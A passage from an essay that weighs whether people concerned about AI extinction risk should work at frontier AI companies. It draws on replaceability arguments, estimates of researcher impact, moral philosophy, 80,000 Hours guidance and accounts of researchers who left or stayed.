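The replacement may already do capabilities work elsewhere. Suppose the company hires a researcher from a rival, the rival hires one from a third AI company, and the third company hires a programmer from a bank. If each person is 80 percent as productive as the one they replace, the programmer adds 0.8³ × 32 = 16.4 minutes a year.

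The two researchers in the middle have only changed employers. The field as a whole has the programmer instead of the person who declined, so that person's net effect would have been 15.6 minutes, not 6.4. Todd (2012) calls this the "iteration effect" in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* and criticises analyses that stop at the first replacement.

It also matters what the last person in the chain would otherwise have done. If the programmer would have stayed at the bank, AI safety loses nothing when the company recruits them. If the last recruit comes from a safety organisation, declining the job may reduce safety research. Accepting it can have the same effect, because a safety researcher who joins a capabilities team also leaves a vacancy, which a small nonprofit may struggle to fill. Similarly, after star scientists died, the outsiders who took over their subfields wrote less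 elsewhere.

### Exceptional researchers

Assuming the wide spread of effects, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile adds 17.6 hours a year and one at the 99th adds 5.6. If the second would otherwise take the job, the first has a net effect of 12 hours, more than 100 times the net effect of an average hire. Accounting for replacement reduces the average hire's effect by four fifths, but the 99.9th-percentile researcher's by only about a third.

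With the narrow spread, the exceptional researcher adds 110 minutes and the replacement adds 79, so the net effect is 31 minutes. The replacement would have provided 72 percent of the exceptional researcher's effect, nearly as large a share as for the average hire. How much an exceptional researcher can rely on the replaceability argument therefore depends heavily on how unequal researchers are.

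Among 5,000 researchers, the 99.9th percentile is roughly the fifth best and the 99th is roughly the fiftieth. A company that loses the fifth best might hire the tenth best instead, which would cut the difference under the wide spread to about 5 hours. But the tenth best almost certainly already works at a frontier company, which would then have a large gap to fill. After each company in turn has hired a replacement, the field has lost most of the 17.6 hours.

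A better reason to doubt the 12 hours is that some of a star's effect may come from the job. A research director controls chips and staff, and so would a replacement. If the two differ only in research taste, the AI Futures Project's guesses imply that the replacement would achieve about 73 percent as much with the same chips and staff. The star's net effect would then be just under 5 hours, which is still about 45 times the average hire's 6 minutes.

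### How easily companies find replacements

Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, later apologised for how the organisation had presented the argument. 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a person's direct effect in a job is typically close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015), Todd points out that the argument shows only that someone's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, so a person in a very harmful job could still be responsible for a lot of harm even if their true effect is half what it seems.

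Todd expects a sizeable effect because an employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the person who misses out will do something else. Todd suggests asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. That is good advice, since a hiring manager knows far more about the next candidate than you do, though the manager also has a reason to flatter you.

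*Should you work at a frontier AI company*, the organisation's more recent guide, makes a similar case about AI. According to the guide, an offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the next candidate, even though hiring is imperfect. If the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. The guide also cites the high salaries and fast hiring at these companies as signs that they are short of talent.

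A job offer shows that the company ranked someone first, but not by how much. When hundreds of good people apply, the first and second choices may be almost equally good. High pay is stronger evidence that good candidates are scarce, but it also attracts applicants, so a company can pay a great deal and still have many people to choose from.

Economists would compare how strongly supply and demand respond to pay. When one more qualified person becomes willing to do a job, pay falls slightly, some people leave and employers hire a few more. The share of the newcomer's work that adds to the total is

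demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity).

Suppose a 1 percent fall in pay makes companies want 1 percent more researchers. If the same fall drives away 4 percent of the people willing to do the work, the share is a fifth, and an average hire adds 6 minutes. If it drives away 0.5 percent, the share is two thirds, and the hire adds 21 minutes. Nobody knows these elasticities for frontier AI. Research skill takes years to acquire, which suggests supply responds slowly, and most slowly for the best researchers.

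### Keeping a worse person out

MacAskill thinks altruists can sometimes do more good in a controversial job than in an innocent one. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. The company's carbon dioxide emissions harm people all over the world, but the engineer hired in her place would have caused at least as much harm. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill argues that even the victims of climate change would ask her to accept the job if they understood this.

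Like the harm from carbon dioxide, the risk of extinction from AI falls on everybody regardless of who does the work. But Sophie can be an excellent engineer without raising emissions, whereas a capabilities researcher's skill is exactly what speeds up AI, and companies select for it. If the newcomer speeds up AI by 32 minutes and the replacement would have sped it up by 26, taking the job raises everyone's risk of dying by about one in 8 million for each year of work, on the earlier assumptions. The potential victims would then have a reason to ask the newcomer to decline, unless the newcomer did enough good in other ways.

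MacAskill also discusses Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used his earnings to save 1,200 Jews. Similarly, a capabilities researcher who did half the work of an average colleague would keep out a more productive replacement and slow AI by about 10 minutes a year. However, the researcher would have to deceive their employer and would probably soon lose the job to that replacement.

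The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. In the University of Notre Dame's student reprint, *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the post and push the research further.

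If only outcomes matter, George should accept, because his family would have an income and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse anyway, because the work would betray his deepest commitments. This is an argument from *integrity*, which here means living by one's own convictions.

Williams didn't think such reasons are always decisive. In a companion case, a captain is about to kill 20 people but will release the other 19 if a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. Williams agreed that Jim should probably shoot, and objected only to the idea that the answer was obvious.

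MacAskill replies that integrity can support taking a job one hates. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist company so that he could support Karl Marx, and few people would call that a betrayal of communism. This reply works for someone whose job serves their cause, for example by paying for safety research that nobody else would fund. It doesn't help someone whose only defence is that the company would have found another researcher. The case for accepting is also weaker for most candidates than it was for George. He knew his rival would get more done, but an AI researcher with an offer has some reason to think the next candidate would get less done.

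### Small contributions to a large harm

People often confuse the excuse that someone else would do the work with the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, starts with a scientist who uses the first excuse to justify developing chemical and biological weapons, then separates it from excuses of the second kind.

According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on Glover's essay, Glover accepts that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. But people often think an act makes no difference when it makes a small one, a mistake he calls a "size illusion". For example, a donation won't end a famine, but it may save somebody's life.

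One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000. The expert may have overlooked that 1/6,000 of an enormous harm can still be large.

Glover's best-known example involves 100 villagers who each have 100 beans for lunch. If 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch, every bandit has done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, the villagers all go hungry, even though none of them would notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, the same as if he had stolen a whole lunch.

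Derek Parfit developed the idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the New Statesman's retelling of one of the book's cases, the Harmless Torturers, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly raises the current in a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one press makes, but together the presses leave them all in agony. Parfit thought each torturer still acts wrongly.

Another of Parfit's cases is closer to taking a job that someone else would otherwise take. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone harms nobody.

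Philosophers disagree about whether Parfit's answer works. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses two critics. Frank Jackson denies that people who judge acts by their consequences need to look beyond the effects of each act. Ben Eggleston thinks Parfit's answer implies that merely taking part can matter, which conflicts with what Parfit says elsewhere.

### Whether expected value answers the excuse

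In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) uses only the effects of individual acts to argue that small contributions to a collective harm are wrong. In his example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and places a new order after every 25 sales. Most customers have no effect on the number of chickens that farms raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. Since customers don't know which one they are, each should expect to cause one chicken's suffering.

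If *n* people together cause a harm *B* and a benefit *g*, and one unknown person among them triggers the harm, each person's expected harm is *B*/*n* and their benefit is *g*/*n*. Each should therefore refrain whenever *B* is larger than *g*. Kagan rejects Glover's practice of giving everyone a share of the total. If five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough, the fifth person's share is five lives, even though all 25 would have been saved without them.

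AI companies also make some decisions at fixed intervals. Suppose a company meets once a week to decide whether a new model is ready to release. An extra 32 minutes of progress will usually leave the release date unchanged, but about once in 315 times it will bring it forward by a week, so the average effect is still 32 minutes.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people can often tell they are nowhere near a threshold. In one example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 5,000 more only if sales passed 18,000. Each buyer's chance of triggering those extra shirts is almost zero, because sales have never come close to 18,000, but Kagan's reasoning would put it at about one in 5,000. Budolfson thinks waste and slack in real supply chains act as similar buffers, so buying one chicken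 has far less effect than the average effect per chicken sold.

Some research at AI companies may not make releases happen sooner. If a release has to wait for new chips and the researchers always finish a month early, finishing another 32 minutes early won't change the date. But a better algorithm still makes the model more capable at release, so the work keeps most of its value.

Budolfson's objection applies more naturally to hiring. If there are 50 equally good candidates for ten posts, the first 40 refusals have no effect because someone else is waiting, and each refusal after that leaves a post empty. A candidate who thinks that any number of the others, from none to all 49, is equally likely to refuse has a one in five chance of leaving a post empty by refusing, which matches the average effect of ten posts divided by 50 people. But a candidate who knows that hardly anyone else will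 refuse has practically no chance of leaving a post empty.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, argues that such buffers don't create a conflict between the individual and the group. If five people refuse in this example, their refusals achieve nothing, individually or together. If 45 refuse, five posts stay empty. So anyone who hopes to slow AI by refusing needs to ask how many others might join them, and whether refusing publicly would persuade more people to do so.

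Candidates are not equally good, so the company loses something whenever one refuses, even if others would take the job. Exceptional researchers also have fewer possible replacements. A company might find 50 candidates who could write its training code, but only two or three who could direct its research.

Expected value is a good answer to people who think their contribution is too small to matter, but it doesn't defeat the replaceability argument. If a replacement would do exactly the same work, the expected effect of refusing the job is zero. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another of Chappell's posts, describes how the philosopher Julia Nefsky distinguishes a tiny chance of making a difference from a chance of making only a tiny difference. Refusing a job that a perfect replacement would take fits neither category, because it has no chance of making any difference.

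### Outcomes, doing harm and complicity

On the same assumption about extinction risk, and with the wide spread of effects, the expected deaths for each year of work are:

| | Average hire | Researcher at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| From the researcher's own work | 4,800 | 158,000 |
| From the work the replacement would have done | 3,840 | 50,000 |
| Difference | 960 | 108,000 |

Someone who counts only outcomes should weigh the last row against whatever good the job allows them to do. Suppose each year in the job gives an average researcher skills that they later use for safety work, and that this work saves an expected 2,000 lives that nobody else would have saved. By that standard, the average researcher should accept the job, since 2,000 is more than 960.

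An exceptional researcher might also be better at safety work. If their talent multiplies the benefit by 33, as it does their effect on AI progress, they would save 66,000 lives. They should still decline, because the net harm is 108,000. The average researcher should accept, because a replacement would do most of the same harm, which is much less true for the exceptional researcher. The exceptional researcher's answer depends on the heavy tail. With the narrow spread, they would save about 6,900 lives and do about 4,600 lives' worth of harm, so they should accept.

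Many people think that doing harm is worse than letting someone else do it. Todd's example is that it would be wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman were about to shoot them anyway. On this view, the average researcher can't simply subtract the 3,840 deaths that someone else would have caused in their place. If they have to justify all 4,800 deaths, saving 2,000 lives isn't enough, and that conclusion doesn't depend on a heavy tail.

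However, the hitman intends to kill, while an AI researcher at most creates a risk that they would rather avoid. MacAskill compares careers with harmful side effects to bombing a munitions factory while knowing that some civilians will die. Such a bombing can be justified if it does much more good than harm, but not if it kills 100 people to save 101.

People who accept this distinction usually allow small risks, such as those drivers impose on pedestrians. The average researcher raises everyone's risk of dying by about one in 1.7 million a year, and the star researcher raises it by about one in 50,000. A person could reasonably accept the smaller risk but not the larger one, in which case the heavy tail in researchers' impact matters again.

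Someone concerned with *complicity* objects to taking part in wrongdoing, whether or not their part makes a difference. But Budolfson argues that complicity can itself depend on making a difference. If buying a chicken doesn't increase a farm's income, the buyer hasn't helped the farm to do wrong. By this standard, a researcher is barely complicit if the company could hire someone equally good, because they contribute very little, and deeply complicit if they are a star the company couldn't replace.

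But Budolfson also thinks that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the victim would have suffered just as much without the extra attacker. If building ever more powerful AI without knowing how to control it wrongs the people it endangers, a capabilities researcher looks more like an attacker than a shopper, since they do the dangerous work themselves. On that view, joining is wrong whether the researcher speeds AI progress by six minutes a year or 12 hours, and neither the heavy tail nor whether someone else would take the job matters. If the company's work isn't wrong, the researcher isn't complicit in any wrongdoing, however talented they are.

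## What advisers and researchers recommend

Most people who face this choice will ask for advice long before they calculate an expected value. Experienced people know things that no formula includes. But few of them explain how they reached their view, and many have friends or funders at the AI companies or own shares in them.

### A survey of experts

80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take jobs that advance capabilities, and 11 answered. 80,000 Hours chose people it thought were well informed and knew to hold a range of views, so the number on each side doesn't show how common that view is. It published the answers in full but anonymously, so readers can't tell which of the 11 work for an AI company or own shares in one. The answers are also old. One expert describes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as not yet released.

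Four of the eleven experts advised against capabilities work by default. One of them argued that safety research needs time more than anything else. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, and humanity can last five years after AGI arrives before somebody destroys the world. Researchers can solve half the problem in those five years, so they have to solve the other half before AGI arrives, which takes ten years. For each year AGI arrives before those ten years are up, another twentieth of the problem goes unsolved. The expert thought this loss far outweighed anything a worried employee could gain by influencing colleagues.

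The other seven were more open to such jobs, usually with conditions. One expert thought the skills a junior person gains do more good than their work does harm. That expert would probably reconsider if advancing capabilities turned out to be extremely bad, especially if a month of capabilities progress did much more harm than a month of alignment progress did good. The advice also didn't cover senior jobs such as raising money for a company or publicising its results, which speed up capabilities a great deal and teach little that is useful for safety work.

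This argument holds only if the junior person's effect is small and they later use their skills for safety. Another expert worried about the second condition, because someone might join OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, make friends there, and come to believe that people exaggerate the risk, without ever hearing an argument they would have accepted at the start. That expert would still recommend a capabilities job for learning, but only to people who stay friends with others who worry about AI.

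New skills also take time to make up for the work lost while learning them, as Todd discussed in May 2026 on *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Someone who spends a year becoming 20 percent more productive needs about five years to make up for that year. Todd thinks people should still plan for at least five or ten years. But someone who expects AI to take over AI research within three years, and who could have gone straight into safety work, would need a much larger gain in skill to justify the delay.

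### 80,000 Hours' own advice

80,000 Hours based its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company* on this survey and two later ones. It published the guide in June 2023 and last made major changes to it in August 2024. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work "where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI" until somebody knows how to build such AI safely.

80,000 Hours recommends some jobs in safety research, governance and security even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. It advises against most other jobs, from training larger models to marketing, unless the candidate trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them.

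Among technical jobs, it thinks building larger models speeds up AI the most and fine-tuning the least. This ranking may be out of date, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model a month after the update, and much of such models' ability comes from training after the initial stage.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious. In an earlier version of its advice, it wrote that "many roles" had high potential for reducing risk, but it now writes "some roles". Between the two versions, several senior safety researchers left OpenAI, complaining of too little support. 80,000 Hours is also wary of the argument that harmful work now is acceptable if it enables good work later, because people can use that argument to justify unethical actions, but it doesn't rule the argument out.

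80,000 Hours lists personal qualities that suit someone to these jobs, including an excellent understanding of the risks, independence of mind and readiness to quit. The list does not include research ability, although the harm someone does in a capabilities job may depend heavily on it.

80,000 Hours has ties to the companies it assesses. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses this in a footnote. It also advertises jobs at frontier companies.

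Todd's short answer in 2026 was still that it's complicated. He thinks people disagree mainly because they put different odds on catastrophe. Those who expect alignment research to fail want an indefinite pause, and see work at a frontier company as useless or worse. Those who think AI is coming anyway, and that humanity will probably survive it, are keener on joining to improve the odds. Todd also finds it suspiciously convenient when someone concludes that their most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He suggests writing down in advance what would make you leave, and showing it to friends who will hold you to it. (Anthropic's Claude was a sponsor of the podcast.)

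Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, took a harder line in the second half of 2026. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he calls pressuring these companies a legitimate career, whether from outside or as an employee who speaks up. In a separate plea to their staff, he writes that helping with capabilities "looks worse than before", especially if it hastens the point at which AI can improve itself without people. His reason is that many technical staff expect AI to be able to take over AI research between 2027 and 2029, which would leave little time to prepare.

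The same deadline could be a reason to stay for a while. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says frontier staff have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities and won commitments from it, and others who left for government or nonprofit work.

### Refusing every job

Joe Rogero gives a simpler answer. When software engineers ask whether they should work at a frontier company, Rogero always tells them "No".

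Rogero believes that no company is on course to make superhuman AI safe. If so, capabilities staff bring extinction closer, while safety staff mostly give the company an excuse to keep going. Rogero doesn't expect one more safety researcher to change the odds much, and thinks that most recruits will gradually adopt their employer's view. Rogero also doesn't accept the argument from skills, because anyone a frontier company would hire for research can probably already do good research elsewhere. This may be true of experienced researchers, but it's less convincing for the junior people the survey's expert had in mind.

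Rogero concedes that a recruit may be replaceable, doing the job no better than the next engineer, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job". This argument rests on the small chance that a recruit turns out to be exceptionally good, though Rogero doesn't develop it.

Rogero's case rests mostly on the low odds of success, but it can't rest on them entirely. If AI is certain to kill everyone whenever it arrives, an average researcher who brings it forward by 32 minutes takes 32 minutes of life from each of 8 billion people, or about 490,000 years in total. That is a serious harm, but it doesn't change whether humanity survives. Acceleration affects survival only if people could use the extra time to prevent the catastrophe, and Rogero thinks governments might agree to a global halt.

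Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, written in early 2024, argues specifically against safety jobs at these companies. Ellen thinks that engineers make AI systems more complex faster than safety researchers can learn to contain them, and that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies to sell them. Ellen adds that managers can move safety staff to other work when competition gets tougher, and that a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealists and reassure politicians.

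Ellen doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects, and some of the evidence is weak. For example, Ellen had heard only second-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend time on its Gemini models, and admitted being unable to confirm it.

Someone asked Ellen why it would be worse for a safety-minded person to take such a job than for anyone else. Ellen replied that it was limiting to treat this as an individual decision, because if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the companies, a whole community would notice and might start to restrict them. Jobs that would still be filled after one person's refusal could stay empty if a whole community stayed away, so an adviser may have a much larger effect than a candidate. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that even jobs outside safety could be the best step for some of its readers.

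A commenter went further than 80,000 Hours, arguing that taking a capabilities job was probably good. The commenter reasoned that somebody else would otherwise do the work about as well, so the company would mainly gain an employee who worries about extinction. The commenter added that colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's warnings more easily than an engineer's. This view depends almost entirely on the candidate being replaceable, so it is much weaker for an exceptional candidate.

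### Joining to improve the odds

One of Rogero's critics assumed a 20 percent chance that frontier companies will build superintelligence that does what people want. The critic thought that a safety researcher who raised that chance to 20.01 percent would have achieved something incredible, and that such gains would far outweigh any speed-up to AI progress.

Another commenter replied with numbers for the other side, supposing that nonprofits would have an 80 percent chance of solving the problem if they had enough time. If the two efforts succeed or fail independently, the researcher's 0.01 points help only in the 20 percent of cases where the nonprofits fail, so they are worth 0.002 points. Harm to the nonprofits' chances matters only in the 80 percent of cases where the companies fail. The researcher therefore does net harm if working at the company lowers the nonprofits' chances by more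 than 0.0025 points, since 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002.

The commenters didn't say how much acceleration that would take. If each extra year raises the nonprofits' chances by one percentage point, a change of 0.0025 points corresponds to about 22 hours, and an average capabilities researcher would need 41 years to speed up AI by that much. On these figures, a safety researcher whose work only occasionally helps capabilities should join.

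But the figure of 0.01 points is also a guess, and a generous one. If 1,000 safety researchers each achieved it, together they would raise the odds of success by ten points. The critic was also recommending alignment work, whereas someone on a capabilities team would cause the acceleration without producing the gain that is supposed to make up for it.

Carlsmith, who moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, doesn't use a calculation of this kind or say how much his own work might speed up AI. He concedes that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in speeding up capabilities. He thinks that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever their company is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But he believes that a particular person's work can outweigh this effect, and that some people in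 AI safety have been too wary of safety work that also advances capabilities.

Carlsmith's case for taking the job rests on what a careful company can do at the frontier and on how well the job suits him. Neither reason would justify taking an ordinary capabilities job unless the candidate was confident that the company as a whole does good. Carlsmith let communications staff at his old and new employers read his account before he published it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

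A reader objected that someone who helps evaluate Claude shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation is bad. Carlsmith agreed the conflict of interest was real but planned to accept Anthropic shares anyway, at least for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and freedom. He planned to reconsider later. Another Anthropic employee said shares had hardly affected their own decisions at work. A reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them.

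### People who left

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thinks neither company acts responsibly. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

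Coxon's appeal rests on a moral limit and on what researchers could achieve together, so it would apply to a median researcher as much as to a top one. He didn't claim that AI would arrive later without him.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the race would force it to. According to Huamani of the Associated Press, Anthropic's position is that it will put safety before speed when the two conflict.

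Two leaders of safety teams at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed much of what Coxon said but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that employees worry more the more senior they are. So people can agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to work at a frontier company. Both men do safety work, so their decision to stay is not an endorsement of capabilities jobs.

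Others have tried to change the companies without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter that called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. If they succeeded, they could delay that development far longer than they would by resigning one at a time.

Many other departures are weaker evidence. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him on constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", but CNN (2026) notes that he didn't say why he was leaving. Two co-founders of xAI quit in the same week without a clear explanation. According to the newsletter *The Lab Vibepocalypse*, the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat left to start a company that aims to build self-improving AI, so they weren't refusing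 to do capabilities work.

Public statements are also a biased sample of opinion. People who turn down an offer have little reason to announce it, and some who leave can't speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing staff promise not to criticise it. Wiblin reports that Google DeepMind has had staff sign contracts that ban them for life from criticising Google.

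### How large an effect the advice assumes

Hardly any of these people say how much they think one researcher speeds up AI, and none quantifies how unequal researchers are. The nearest to an estimate is an average of one in 6,000, which an expert in the survey derived from conference attendance.

Two other experts in the survey gave answers that seem to conflict, but both can be right if most researchers have little effect and a few have a large one. One wrote that the effect of an individual engineer or researcher "is usually small" and that the benefits of a job can easily outweigh it. The other wrote that AI talent is extremely concentrated and that top researchers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress.

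A third expert considered the rare case of a researcher at a large company whose insight would bring AGI forward by six months. The expert thought revealing the insight would probably do harm, but the researcher could choose not to reveal it. The expert therefore thought a capabilities job could still be worth taking for someone who helps rival companies trust one another.

Keeping quiet about such insights would remove little of the expected harm. A six-month speedup is about 8,000 times what the average researcher adds in a year. Under the Pareto distribution with *a* = 1.22, only about two researchers in a million would add that much in a year, and they would account for about 9 percent of the total effect. Under the lognormal distributions, they would account for almost none. Over 90 percent of the expected harm would come from smaller advances, which an employee would normally share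 without hesitation.
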